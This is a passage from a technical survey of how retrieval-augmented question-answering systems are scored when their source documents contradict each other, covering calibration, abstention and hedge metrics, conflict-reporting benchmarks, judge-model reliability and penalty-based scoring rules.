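| Qwen3-4B | 0.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 22.0 | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 19.3 | 16.5% |
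| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.4 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 11.4% |
| Average | 4.8 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 20.2 | 18.6% |

The exception is Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the six, whose confidence fell almost as far as its accuracy in both page orders. A small model can therefore respond to a contradiction about as much as it should. It did much worse when given only the incorrect page. The published shifts imply that its confidence was 12 points lower than with only the correct page, while its accuracy was 58 points lower. For the average model, the falls were about 5 and 49 points. As in Setiawan's study, models given only a false page had nothing but their own memory to check it against.

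Adding the correct page to the incorrect one also creates a contradiction, but four of the six models became more certain on average when the correct page came first. Han and colleagues suggest that confidence often depends on which page most influences the answer, rather than on whether the pages disagree.

All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first. The advantage ranged from 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which could be due to chance, to 19.3 points for Phi-4. On average, the models answered about 15% of the questions correctly only when the correct page came first, and about 4% only when it came second. A search engine cannot reliably put the correct page first, so confidence that depends on order is partly arbitrary.

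In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol. It answered "yes" when the correct page came first and "no" when the incorrect page came first, with a probability of nearly 100% both times. The contradiction is debatable, since the "correct" excerpt says exercise raises HDL cholesterol and lowers triglycerides, while the other says only that it doesn't lower cholesterol "directly". A careful reader might reconcile the two, but that would not justify near certainty in opposite answers when only the page order changed.

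Results for Meditron3-8B, a medical model, show why ECE should not be used alone. When the model was given both pages, with the incorrect one first, instead of only the correct page, its ECE improved from 0.082 to 0.022, but its accuracy fell by 19 points. The published figures imply that the model had been underconfident with the correct page, so the drop brought its accuracy closer to its stated confidence. Its Brier score worsened from 0.083 to 0.194 and its AUROC from 0.809 to 0.654, so its confidence became less useful for deciding which questions to skip.

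### A conflict-aware score

When the models saw only the incorrect page, skipping their least confident answers lowered average accuracy on the rest by 1 to 2 points compared with answering everything. When they saw both pages, with the incorrect one first, the same method raised accuracy by 5.9 points at 75% coverage and by 9.7 points at 25%.

Han and colleagues therefore built a score that also estimates the risk of a confident error:

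s = (1 − a)c − a·r

Here c is the model's confidence, r is the predicted probability that the answer is confidently wrong, and a sets their relative weights. With a = 0.5, an answer with 95% confidence and a predicted risk of 60% scores 0.175. An answer with 80% confidence and a predicted risk of 10% scores 0.35, so the system would give the second answer before the first.

The risk estimate comes from a logistic regression whose inputs are the model's confidence and numerical representations of the question and pages. The researchers used 80% of the questions to train a separate regression for each model and condition, counting wrong answers with more than 70% confidence as confident errors. They tested the risk estimate on the remaining 184 questions. The table shows its accuracy gain over ranking by confidence alone, in percentage points averaged over the six models.

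| Target coverage | Incorrect page only | Both pages, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| 25% | 33.4 | 14.4 |

At the 25% target, accuracy with only the incorrect page was 72.6% using the new score and 39.2% using confidence alone. With both pages, it was 94.1% using the new score and 79.7% using confidence alone.

At that target, the models answered an average of 22% to 25% of the questions with the new score and 39% to 40% with the confidence-only method. Qwen3-4B accounts for much of this difference, because it still answered 78% of its questions with the confidence-only method in the incorrect-page condition, probably because many answers tied near 100% confidence. But the difference in coverage explains little of the gain, since Llama, Meditron and Qwen3.5-9B had nearly equal coverage under both methods in that condition and still gained 29 to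 36 points.

A more serious limitation is that each detector was trained on labelled answers from the same condition it was tested in. In use, it is unknown whether the system has received one false page or a contradictory pair. A version trained on a substitute label, based on how far confidence had fallen, detected errors less well than raw confidence did. The gains show that the inputs contain information about errors that confidence misses, but the detectors do not yet provide a general method of abstaining.

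### Measuring conflict before the reader answers

A different approach is to calculate the disagreement between documents before generating an answer. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, use a small model, Llama-3-8B, to score how strongly each passage supports each candidate answer. A formula combines these scores and counts part of the conflict as uncertainty. If uncertainty is below 0.35, the larger Llama-3-70B answers directly. Between 0.35 and 0.65, it explains that the sources disagree, and from 0.65 upward it abstains.

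In the treaty example, suppose the archive assigns 0.8 to 1918, the history book assigns 0.8 to 1919, and each leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and their shared ignorance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The system adds 60% of the conflict to the ignorance, which gives an uncertainty of 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.424. Each date gets half of the remainder, or 0.288, and the reader reports both.

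The formula handles documents one at a time, so its result can depend on their order. Suppose a third document also supports 1918 with a score of 0.8. If the system processes the book that contradicts the others second, the final uncertainty is 0.22 and the reader answers 1918. If it processes that book last, the uncertainty is 0.47 and the reader reports a disagreement. Page order similarly changed the answers on HealthContradict.

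Hossain and colleagues report these results, with percentages for the last four columns:

| System | ECE | Refusal precision | Refusal recall | Refusal F1, reported | Refusal F1, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.245 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Self-RAG | 0.182 | 42.1 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| Corrective RAG | 0.154 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| EvidentialRAG | 0.122 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

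The reported F1 of 71.5 for EvidentialRAG does not match its precision and recall, which give 2 × 72.5 × 68.3 / (72.5 + 68.3) = 70.3. The gap is too large to come from rounding. Averaging over the three runs cannot explain it either, because the average of several F1 scores is never higher than the F1 of the average precision and recall. Using 70.3 instead of 71.5 does not change the ranking.

The ECE comparison is harder to interpret because the paper defines confidence for EvidentialRAG, as the combined score of the chosen answer, but not for the other three systems. Its comparison of settings within EvidentialRAG is more informative. On questions with unreliable or contradictory documents, ECE fell from 0.182 when the formula moved none of the conflict into uncertainty to 0.122 at the 60% setting. Some of that improvement may come from generally lower confidence, since the same change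 reduces the score of each date in the treaty example from 0.48 to 0.288.

The refusal figures also cover more than abstention. Hossain and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it declines to answer or if it reports that the sources disagree and gives no definitive answer. A system could therefore earn a high refusal F1 on contradictory documents just by reporting the disagreement, without ever abstaining.

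## Scoring hedges and answers that give several sides

When a response reports a disagreement, a test can check whether the answers it includes are the right ones. Researchers first developed such tests for ambiguous questions, which have several right answers, and later adapted them to contradictions.

### Scoring a set of answers

The question "In which year was Michael Jordan born?" has at least two right answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer scientist. AmbigQA (Min, Michael et al., 2020) scores such questions by comparing the set of answers a system gives with a reference set. Precision is the share of the given answers that are right, recall is the share of the right answers that the system gives, and F1 combines the two as it does for abstentions. If the reference set contains only these two years, the response "1963" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5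 and an F1 of 0.67.

These scores don't depend on which person each year is matched to. A response that wrongly gave 1956 for the basketball player and 1963 for the scientist would get full marks. AmbigQA therefore has a stricter score, which also requires the system to write a precise version of the question for each answer, such as "In which year was the basketball player Michael Jordan born?" Credit for a right answer then depends on how closely the system's question matches the reference question.

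Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues built ASQA (2022), a dataset of ambiguous questions with paragraph-length answers. To score a response, they had a second model read it and use it to answer more precise versions of the question. If a response swaps two people's birth years, the second model gets both questions wrong. Lee, Ye and Choi studied the same problem with retrieved documents in AmbigDocs (2024), which asks about names shared by different people or things. They distinguish responses that match every answer to the right person or thing from responses that merge facts about several of them.

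### A planted birth year

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built RAMDocs by adding planted documents to questions from AmbigDocs. In their example, one document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for the scientist, and an altered one gives 1998 for the basketball player. Their exact-match rule counts a response as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the wrong answers that only planted documents support. The table compares this rule with the set scores.

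| Years given | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 and 1956 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| 1963, 1956 and 1998 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 | no |
| 1963 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | no |
| 1963 and 1998 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |

Repeating all three years earns a higher F1 than giving one valid year. If the documents contain v valid answers and w planted ones, listing them all earns an F1 of 2v/(2v + w). With two valid answers and at most two planted ones, listing everything scores at least as high as naming one valid answer. A reader can therefore inflate its recall and F1 by listing every answer it finds, much as it can inflate its abstention F1 by always abstaining.

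Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall here, because passing on false information can do more harm than leaving out a valid answer. F1 weights the two equally. The F0.5 column, calculated as 1.25PR/(0.25P + R), gives precision more weight, which reverses the order of the second and third rows.

Exact matching gives no credit for either error, but a system that lists every answer it finds can still do well over the whole test. RAMDocs has 500 questions, each with one to three valid answers and up to two planted documents. The questions average 0.61 planted documents each, so at least 39% have none, and the right response to those is to list every answer in the documents. A system that extracted every answer perfectly and never rejected any would score at least 39%.

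None of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested did that well. The best ordinary system, Llama 3.3 70B with all the documents in one prompt, scored 32.6%. With the same prompt, GPT-4o mini scored 25.0% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 20.6%. Failure to reject planted answers therefore can't explain all the errors. These systems must also have missed valid answers or added wrong ones when no planted document was present.

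The researchers' own method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies debate for up to three rounds, and an aggregator combines their answers. With Llama, the method scored 34.4%. Joining the copies' first answers gave an F1 of 59.8%, compared with 68.6% when the aggregator reconciled them. Listing every answer therefore did worse in practice than in theory, presumably because the copies misread some documents or took answers from irrelevant ones.

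RAMDocs also varies how many documents support each valid answer. On 200 questions with two valid answers and no planted documents, Wang and colleagues gave one answer a single document and the other one to three. As the imbalance grew, the single-prompt method's score fell by up to 8%. In a separate test with up to three planted documents, the score fell by 46%.

### Whether the response reports a conflict

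The two valid birth years belong to different people, so they don't contradict each other. When answers do contradict each other, a list of them is incomplete unless it says so. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), in *WikiContradict*, made this a condition for full credit. Their 253 questions come from passages that Wikipedia editors had flagged as inconsistent. In one case, one passage gives three as the number of monks who know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and another gives two. Their rules would grade responses as follows:

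| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| The passages contradict each other: one gives three monks, the other two | correct |
| Three monks | partially correct |
| One passage gives three and the other two, but three is more likely | partially correct |
| Two or three monks | incorrect |
| I cannot tell | incorrect |

The fourth grade is debatable. "Two or three monks" contains more information than "three monks" and is less likely to mislead, yet it gets a lower grade because it doesn't show that the passages disagree. The third grade penalises any preference between the passages, which is reasonable only because Hou and colleagues treat them as equally trustworthy.

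Human graders applied these rules to five models from 2023 and 2024 on 48 of the questions. With an ordinary prompt, between 2.1% and 10.4% of each model's responses were correct, and over 80% were partially correct. When the prompt told the models to take contradictions into account, Llama 3 70B rose from 10.4% to 43.8% correct, but GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 6.3% to 10.4%. If partially correct responses earned half a point, Llama 3 would score 67% and GPT-4 Turbo 51% with that prompt, which would shrink the gap between them from 33 points to 16.

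Llama improved mainly on contradictions that are plain on the surface. It handled 60.0% of these correctly, but only 17.6% of those that require reasoning. For example, one passage about the sinking of the *Lusitania* gives the number of people aboard and the number who died, and the reader has to subtract to see that the result contradicts the number of survivors in the other passage.

A reader can also report conflicts that don't exist. When asked directly whether the passages contradicted each other, GPT-4 found the contradiction and explained it reasonably about 88% of the time. But after the researchers edited the passages to agree, it confirmed that they were consistent only 44% of the time and invented a conflict in the rest. Llama 3 70B scored 77% and 48%. A test containing only contradictions would miss this fault and would reward a reader that always claimed a conflict.

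### Which answers conflict with which

Some questions have both compatible and contradictory answers. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, score conflicts pair by pair. They built a dataset, NatConfQA, from fact-checking collections on climate change and COVID-19, with 269 questions whose answers conflict and 408 whose answers don't. A judge model first splits a response into separate answers and lists the pairs that the response presents as conflicting. It then computes four scores:

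- Answer recall is the share of reference answers that the response contains.
- Answer precision is the share of the response's answers that appear in the passages.
- Conflict recall is the share of truly conflicting pairs that the response presents as conflicting.
- Conflict precision is the share of pairs presented as conflicting that really do conflict in the passages.

When a reader must report all three birth years, the years form three pairs. Only 1963 and 1998 conflict, because both are given for the basketball player, while 1956 is for the other man. The answer "The sources disagree on whether it was 1963, 1956 or 1998" presents all three pairs as conflicting, so its conflict recall is 1 and its conflict precision is 0.33. An answer that distinguishes the two men and reports a conflict only about the basketball player scores 1 on both.

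Answer precision would not penalise the planted year, 1998, because Nachshoni and colleagues check answers against the passages, and 1998 appears in one. They do this because their reference lists may be incomplete. The rule suits their dataset, which has no planted documents, but would be wrong for RAMDocs.

In May 2025 they tested eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. With an ordinary prompt, conflict recall ranged from 37.8% for GPT-4o to 67.8% for o3, while conflict precision was above 80% for every model. Adding a sentence that asked the models to point out conflicts raised recall by 7.5 to 27.6 points. The gain was much smaller on questions that mix compatible and conflicting answers, as these averages of conflict recall show:

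| Questions | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 54.5% | 71.3% |
| Open, with all answers in conflict | 53.1% | 72.9% |
| Open, with only some answers in conflict | 46.0% | 53.3% |

The published F1 for conflicts is less useful than recall. GPT-4o's published F1 is 67.2%, but with a precision of 85.4% and a recall of 37.8%, it should be at most 52.4%. The discrepancy is probably because precision is undefined for a response that reports no conflict. If so, the F1 average excludes these responses, which are the worst failures, while recall still counts them.

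On questions without conflicts, asking the models to identify conflicts lowered their answer F1 by up to 5.5 points across the four models tested. Nachshoni and colleagues don't report how often the models then claimed a conflict that wasn't there, a fault Hou and colleagues found in GPT-4.

Half of the 160 responses checked by hand contained errors. In 42% of the faulty responses, the model gave only one of the answers, and in 5% it gave none. Two other kinds of error are harder for a program to catch. In 17%, the model obscured the conflict, for instance by turning estimates of 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C for global warming into a rise of "between 0.45 to 0.8". In 13%, it invented a way to reconcile the answers, such as a rise of 0.45 °C until 1945 and 0.8 °C afterwards. Both of these example responses would pass a check that only searches for the two numbers.

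### Viewpoints and the reasons for them

*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also scores the reasons a reader gives for each side. Its test, ConfRAG, has 1,814 questions with an average of 9.58 web pages each, and 57.2% of the questions have contradictory answers. The reader receives five of the pages and the number of viewpoints they contain. It must sort the pages into that many groups and write an answer and a list of reasons for each group.

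The clustering score compares the reader's groups with the reference groups. It is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. A grouping that leaves out a page or uses one twice also gets 0. For answer coverage, a program matches the reader's answers to the reference answers and computes

answer coverage = M / √(given answers × reference answers)

where M is the number of matches. This equals √(PR), so it has the same weakness as F1. In the birth-year example, "1963" would earn 0.71 and all three years 0.82. Telling the reader how many answers to give mostly closes this loophole, but it also makes the task easier than in real use, where nobody knows the number in advance. Reason coverage applies the same formula to the reasons under each matched answer, and reasons under an unmatched answer earn nothing.

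| | Clustering | Answer coverage | Reason coverage | Valid groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.370 | 0.452 | 0.151 | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 | 84.9% |
| People (150 questions) | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 | 100% |

For clustering, Yuan and colleagues' figures suggest that breaking the format rules is the models' main problem, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Invalid groupings score zero, so GPT-4.1 must have averaged about 0.61 on its valid ones, fairly close to people's 0.69. Invalid groupings therefore account for almost two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4.1 and people, although the valid ones may have been on easier questions.

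Models recovered a smaller share of the viewpoints as the number of viewpoints increased. GPT-4.1's answer coverage fell from 0.48 with two viewpoints to 0.32 with four. The models scored higher on contradictory questions than on the others. Yuan and colleagues suggest that opposing answers are easier to separate than answers that differ only in emphasis.

### When a planted answer belongs in the response

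A two-sided answer can be wrong in one test and right in another built from the same material. *X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) turns RAMDocs records into X-RAMDocs-ZHEN, a set of 300 items with short Chinese and English passages. In half of the items, a passage in one language supports the reference answer and a passage in the other supports a false one. A response succeeds on these items if it recognises the conflict and includes the reference answer. "The sources disagree: 1963 or 1998" would pass here but fail in RAMDocs.

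Each rule suits some sets of documents. In RAMDocs, several documents may support a valid answer, and their details can give the reader reason to reject the planted answer. With only two short passages that disagree, the reader may have no reason to prefer either, and picking the right answer would be partly luck.

Kang and colleagues also showed that a program with no understanding of the text could pass their test. They compared a fixed set of search patterns, an ordinary prompt, and a pipeline called X-MADAM-RAG that extracts an answer from each passage and then groups the results. The only model they used was the small Qwen2.5-7B. These are the success rates under the rule above, with items that contain no conflict requiring just the right answer:

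| Method | Original passages | Reworded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Search patterns, no model | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary prompt | 86.7% | 63.0% |
| X-MADAM-RAG | 97.7% | 26.0% |

The original passages used stock phrases such as "the answer is", which the patterns could find. When Kang and colleagues removed these phrases from a sample of 100 items, the patterns stopped working. Of the two model-based methods, the pipeline did better on the original passages but much worse on the reworded ones. Its later steps worked perfectly when the researchers supplied the correct answer for each passage, so its errors came from extracting answers.

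The search patterns still had the lowest rate of unsupported answers on the reworded passages, 0% compared with 19% for the ordinary prompt, because they produced no usable answers at all. Like precision, this rate means little without a measure of how many right answers the system found.

### Telling hedges from abstentions

All these scores assume that someone has already worked out what a response asserts. This is hardest for partial abstentions, such as "I cannot tell from these documents, but it was probably 1998" when 1998 is wrong. A search for "I cannot tell" would label this an abstention, and a search for years would label it a wrong answer. Someone who needs a year may well use the wrong one it gives.

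*MARO*, the November 2026 study of Korean policy reports, classifies responses by a fixed rule. A response is a clean refusal if it contains the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and is shorter than 400 characters. It is a hedge if it contains that phrase but is longer, or if it contains one of seven other phrases about missing information. Any other response is an answer. The questions involve missing information rather than contradictions, but a two-sided answer would raise the same classification problem.

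The study compares a system, also called MARO, with an ordinary retrieval system and with a version of MARO that searches more widely and can replace an unsupported answer with a refusal. Each system answered 10 unanswerable and 90 answerable questions three times. The last two columns below give the F1 for abstention under two ways of treating hedges, calculated from the published counts.

| System | Unanswerable: refused / hedged / answered | Answerable: refused / hedged / answered | F1, hedges as abstentions | F1, hedges as answers |
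|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARO | 0 / 24 / 6 | 0 / 2 / 268 | 0.86 | 0 |
| MARO with refusal check | 24 / 6 / 0 | 21 / 13 / 236 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 30 / 0 / 0 | 55 / 0 / 215 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Moving hedges to a different category drops MARO from first place to last, even though its responses are the same. The other two systems' scores barely change. The exact scores are uncertain because there are only ten unanswerable questions, but the reversal does not depend on small differences.

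Neither treatment describes MARO's hedges well. When asked for a city's 2024 budget for on-demand buses, MARO replied that the reports did not give the figure, then gave subsidy figures for ordinary buses from 2019 and 2020. The researchers think such a response can mislead as much as a confident wrong answer. The ordinary system, however, declined about a fifth of the answerable questions, and in nearly half of those cases it had retrieved at least one passage with relevant evidence. Counting all three labels separately shows both faults.

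The rule has its own weaknesses. The ordinary system's prompt specified the exact refusal phrase that the rule searches for, so that system's refusals were easy to recognise. The rule would count a careful refusal of more than 400 characters as a hedge even if it offered no substitute answer. The researchers compared the rule's refusal label with human verdicts, but nobody checked the boundary between hedges and answers.

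### What keyword matching gets wrong

Keyword matching has a similar problem with wording. ConfRAG counts a reference answer as found if any of its keywords appears in the reader's answer. Yuan and colleagues chose this method because it uses few resources and is repeatable. They acknowledge that it misses some paraphrases and expect this to lower scores slightly.

The loss may be larger than that. People who read the pages and wrote their own answers scored only 0.51 on coverage. Some of the shortfall must come from real mistakes or from different ways of grouping the pages, but it seems unlikely that careful volunteers missed half the viewpoints. One published example concerns whether children are more susceptible to radiation from electronic devices. The keywords for the negative answer are "non-ionizing EMFs", "no consistent evidence" and "cancer". The answer "No, phones are equally safe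 for all ages" expresses the same view but contains none of these keywords.

Keywords can also match the wrong answer. In the same example, the keywords for the positive answer are "children", "radiation" and "electronic devices". The sentence "Children are not more susceptible" contains "children", so a program could credit it as the positive answer. For a question about dairy and colds, one keyword is "No", which is also part of "know" and "not".

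These faults affect both people and models, but perhaps not equally, because GPT-4o wrote the keywords and related models may be more likely to use the same words. GPT-4.1 scored 0.448 on answer coverage and people scored 0.510, but this difference is weak evidence of how far the model falls short.

### How well judge models agree with people

A judge model can recognise paraphrases, but its reliability varies greatly between tests:

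| Test | Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| CONFLICTS | Judge model | 89% |
| WikiContradict | Judge model (Llama 3 70B) | 85% |
| *MARO*, refusals | Judge model | 56% (45 of 80) |
| *MARO*, refusals | Fixed phrases and length | 84% (67 of 80) |
| NatConfQA | Judge model (o4-mini) | correlation of 0.62 to 0.67 |

These figures are hard to compare because agreement depends partly on the mix of labels, as it did for the judge that Khatri and colleagues used. In WikiContradict, people graded 70% of the responses as partially correct, so a judge that always gave this grade would have agreed with them 70% of the time. Llama's 85% agreement is higher, but people accepted only 73% of the responses that it graded as correct.

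Those mistakes affected some models more than others. For four of the five, the judge's share of correct responses was within about two points of the human figure. For the fifth, Mistral-7B, people marked 20.8% of responses correct and the judge marked 39.6%, which raised the model from third place to second. Hou and colleagues explain that Mistral often gave both answers and then tried to reconcile them, and the judge wrongly scored this as an accurate report of the contradiction.

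When the same judge graded seven models on all 253 questions, Mistral-7B came first with 50.6%, ahead of Llama 3 70B with 45.8%. If the judge overrated Mistral there by the same factor as on the smaller set, its true score would be about 27%, and it would not have come first. Checking a sample of responses from each model separately would have revealed the overrating, which could not be seen from the overall agreement of 85%.

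Agreement with people also depends on which model is the judge. On the same responses, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people 87% of the time, but Mixtral 8x7B agreed only 26% of the time, far less than if it had given every response the same grade.

For NatConfQA, a person regraded 120 responses from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both the person's grades and the judge's showed that asking for conflicts raised conflict recall, but by different amounts. The gain was 26.7 points for o3 and 33.3 for Gemini under the person's grades, and 16.6 and 17.9 under the judge's. The person graded far fewer questions, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The result supports using this judge to tell whether a prompt helps, but not how much it helps.

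Judges can also respond to material outside the answer. In *MARO*, a judge graded the same 100 answers twice, with and without a record of the system's final check on its claims. Five answers received different correctness scores, all higher when the judge could see the record. A judge that receives only the question, the reference material and the final response can't make this mistake.

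## Scores that set a price on errors and abstentions

A judge model or a fixed rule labels each response as right, wrong or an abstention, and a test can then combine the three counts into one score. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and an abstention earns r points, often zero. It therefore takes c right answers to make up for one wrong answer.

These values determine when a reader should abstain. If its answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, while abstaining earns r. The two are equal when

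p = (r + c)/(1 + c)

To maximise its expected score, a reader should answer when its confidence is above this break-even value and abstain when it is below. With r = 0, the break-even confidence is 0.50 at c = 1, 0.75 at c = 3 and 0.90 at c = 9. In the treaty example, neither of the two dates deserves more than 50% confidence, so guessing and abstaining have the same expected score at c = 1, and the reader should abstain at any higher c.

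A test designer can also choose the break-even confidence t first. With r = 0, the penalty must then be c = t/(1 − t). Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention sets the same threshold. Subtracting t from these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, so both versions rank readers identically.

### Three readers on the same test

In the earlier test of 100 questions, the documents cannot settle 40 of them. A careful reader abstains on 36 questions and answers 64, getting 48 right and 16 wrong. A second reader always answers and gets 52 right and 48 wrong. A third always abstains.

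| Measure | Careful reader | Always answers | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 25% | 48% | undefined, sometimes reported as 0% |
| Abstention recall | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Abstention F1 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Score at c = 1, r = 0 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Score at c = 3, r = 0 | 0 | −92 | 0 |
| Score at c = 4, r = 0 | −16 | −140 | 0 |

The reader that always answers ranks first on accuracy, and the one that never answers ranks first on abstention recall. That second reader also has the best selective risk if a program reports 0/0 as zero. Under the score with an error penalty c, the careful reader ranks first at c = 1, ties with the reader that never answers at c = 3, and ranks below it at c = 4.

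The careful reader ties with constant abstention at c = 3 because 75% of its answers are right, which is exactly the break-even confidence at that penalty. With r = 0, a reader beats constant abstention only if the share of its answers that are right is above the break-even confidence. The careful reader's loss at c = 4 is not a flaw in the score, because if one error does as much harm as four right answers do good, people are better off without its 64 answers.

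Some of the reader's answers might still be worth giving. Suppose 28 of its 30 most confident answers are right. Giving only those 30 would earn 28 − (2 × 4) = 20 points at c = 4. A negative score can therefore result from the reader having too little knowledge or from using the wrong threshold for the penalty.

The choice of r also matters. *Lost in Contrast*, a 2026 study of questions about images, compares a score that gives nothing for abstentions with one that gives a full point when the labels support the abstention. If the 100-question test added a point for each correct abstention, a system that always abstained would score 40 at any c. The careful reader would score 62 at c = 1 but only 30 at c = 3. This credit makes sense when "the documents do not settle this" is the right response, but it makes the score for constant abstention depend on the share of questions that call for abstention,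 as abstention F1 does.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Accuracy sets both c and r to zero, so the break-even confidence is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why language models still state falsehoods confidently despite training meant to prevent it. Developers optimise models for tests, and most tests reward guessing. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because a reader still gains by guessing when its search doesn't produce a confident answer.

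Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair response containing factual errors. Kalai and colleagues propose changing these mainstream tests instead of adding more specialised ones. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns zero. (The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) Candidates in several school and university entrance exams are told that wrong answers are penalised in this way.

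A 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while the later GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores higher under any penalty above about 0.08 points per error. At a penalty of c = 1, both models score below zero.

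The example also suggests a limit to the argument about incentives, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy here. Accuracy tests don't force developers to build models that always guess, but they do make a model that abstains more look as if it knows less. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against the other model's 20.2%.

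The same study tested whether a different score would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answered each question twice and checked whether its answers were consistent. If they were not, the system abstained. The table shows average scores per question before and after adding this check.

| Model | Accuracy | c = 1, penalty not stated | c = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
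| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The consistency check lowered accuracy for every model but raised every score that penalised errors, whether or not the question stated the scoring rule. Penalising errors was therefore enough to make the check look worthwhile. Stating the rule also helped, because the models abstained more when they were told how abstentions would be scored. Without the check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

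### Would people accept more abstentions?

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* objects that people would abandon a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Estimating confidence also takes extra computation, which the article considers affordable in medicine or finance but not in a free consumer service.

The 30% is a guess about user behaviour and model knowledge. The article calls it conservative in light of the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, but their closest figure is a hypothetical about birthdays that appear only once in training data. The objection also doesn't account for the choice of c. At c = 1, a well-calibrated model abstains only when its answer is more likely wrong than right, so 30 abstentions per 100 questions would withhold at most 15 right answers and at least 15 wrong ones. A company that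 thinks its users would prefer the guesses could set c lower.

The point about computation is stronger, because the consistency check needs three model calls instead of one. When documents contradict each other, though, a model can give a two-sided answer instead of guessing or abstaining, and that gives the person something to use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out hedges and other ways of expressing uncertainty.

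### Whether models follow a stated price

Stating a penalty can improve a model's decisions only if the model takes the penalty's size into account. Moon (2026) tested whether models do this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using twelve versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and factual questions without retrieved documents. Moon prompted each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below t, and told it that an abstention would score t.

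The models responded to the wording of the prompt and largely ignored t. At t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Under the scoring rule, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered abstention by 5.5 points without the added line and by 0.8 points with it.

The models may have had no usable estimate of their chance of being right, so Moon supplied one, showing a model its own answer with a stated probability of being correct and asking whether to answer or abstain. At 80%, for example, a model should answer if t = 0.5 and abstain if t = 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring t, the models averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored much higher, at 0.46 and 0.31, but still barely adjusted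 their abstentions when they had to judge for themselves how likely their answers were to be correct.

The four leading models in the table above did better, abstaining more as t rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored lower at c = 3 and c = 9 than they would have by always abstaining, so they adjusted too little.

### Priced scores in use

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) introduced effective reliability, a score for models that answer questions about images. It gives full or partial credit for an answer that at least one human annotator gave, −c for an answer that no annotator gave, and 0 for an abstention. A model's score cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy, and equals it if the model abstains exactly when it would be wrong.

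Results are reported at penalties of c = 1, 10 and 100, which for simple right-or-wrong answers correspond to break-even confidences of 50%, 91% and 99%. The higher penalties can make every system look useless. At c = 10 and c = 100, every fixed policy that *Lost in Contrast* (2026) tested on two image collections scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Scores that low mostly reflect the number of errors and are little help in judging how many questions a system can answer.

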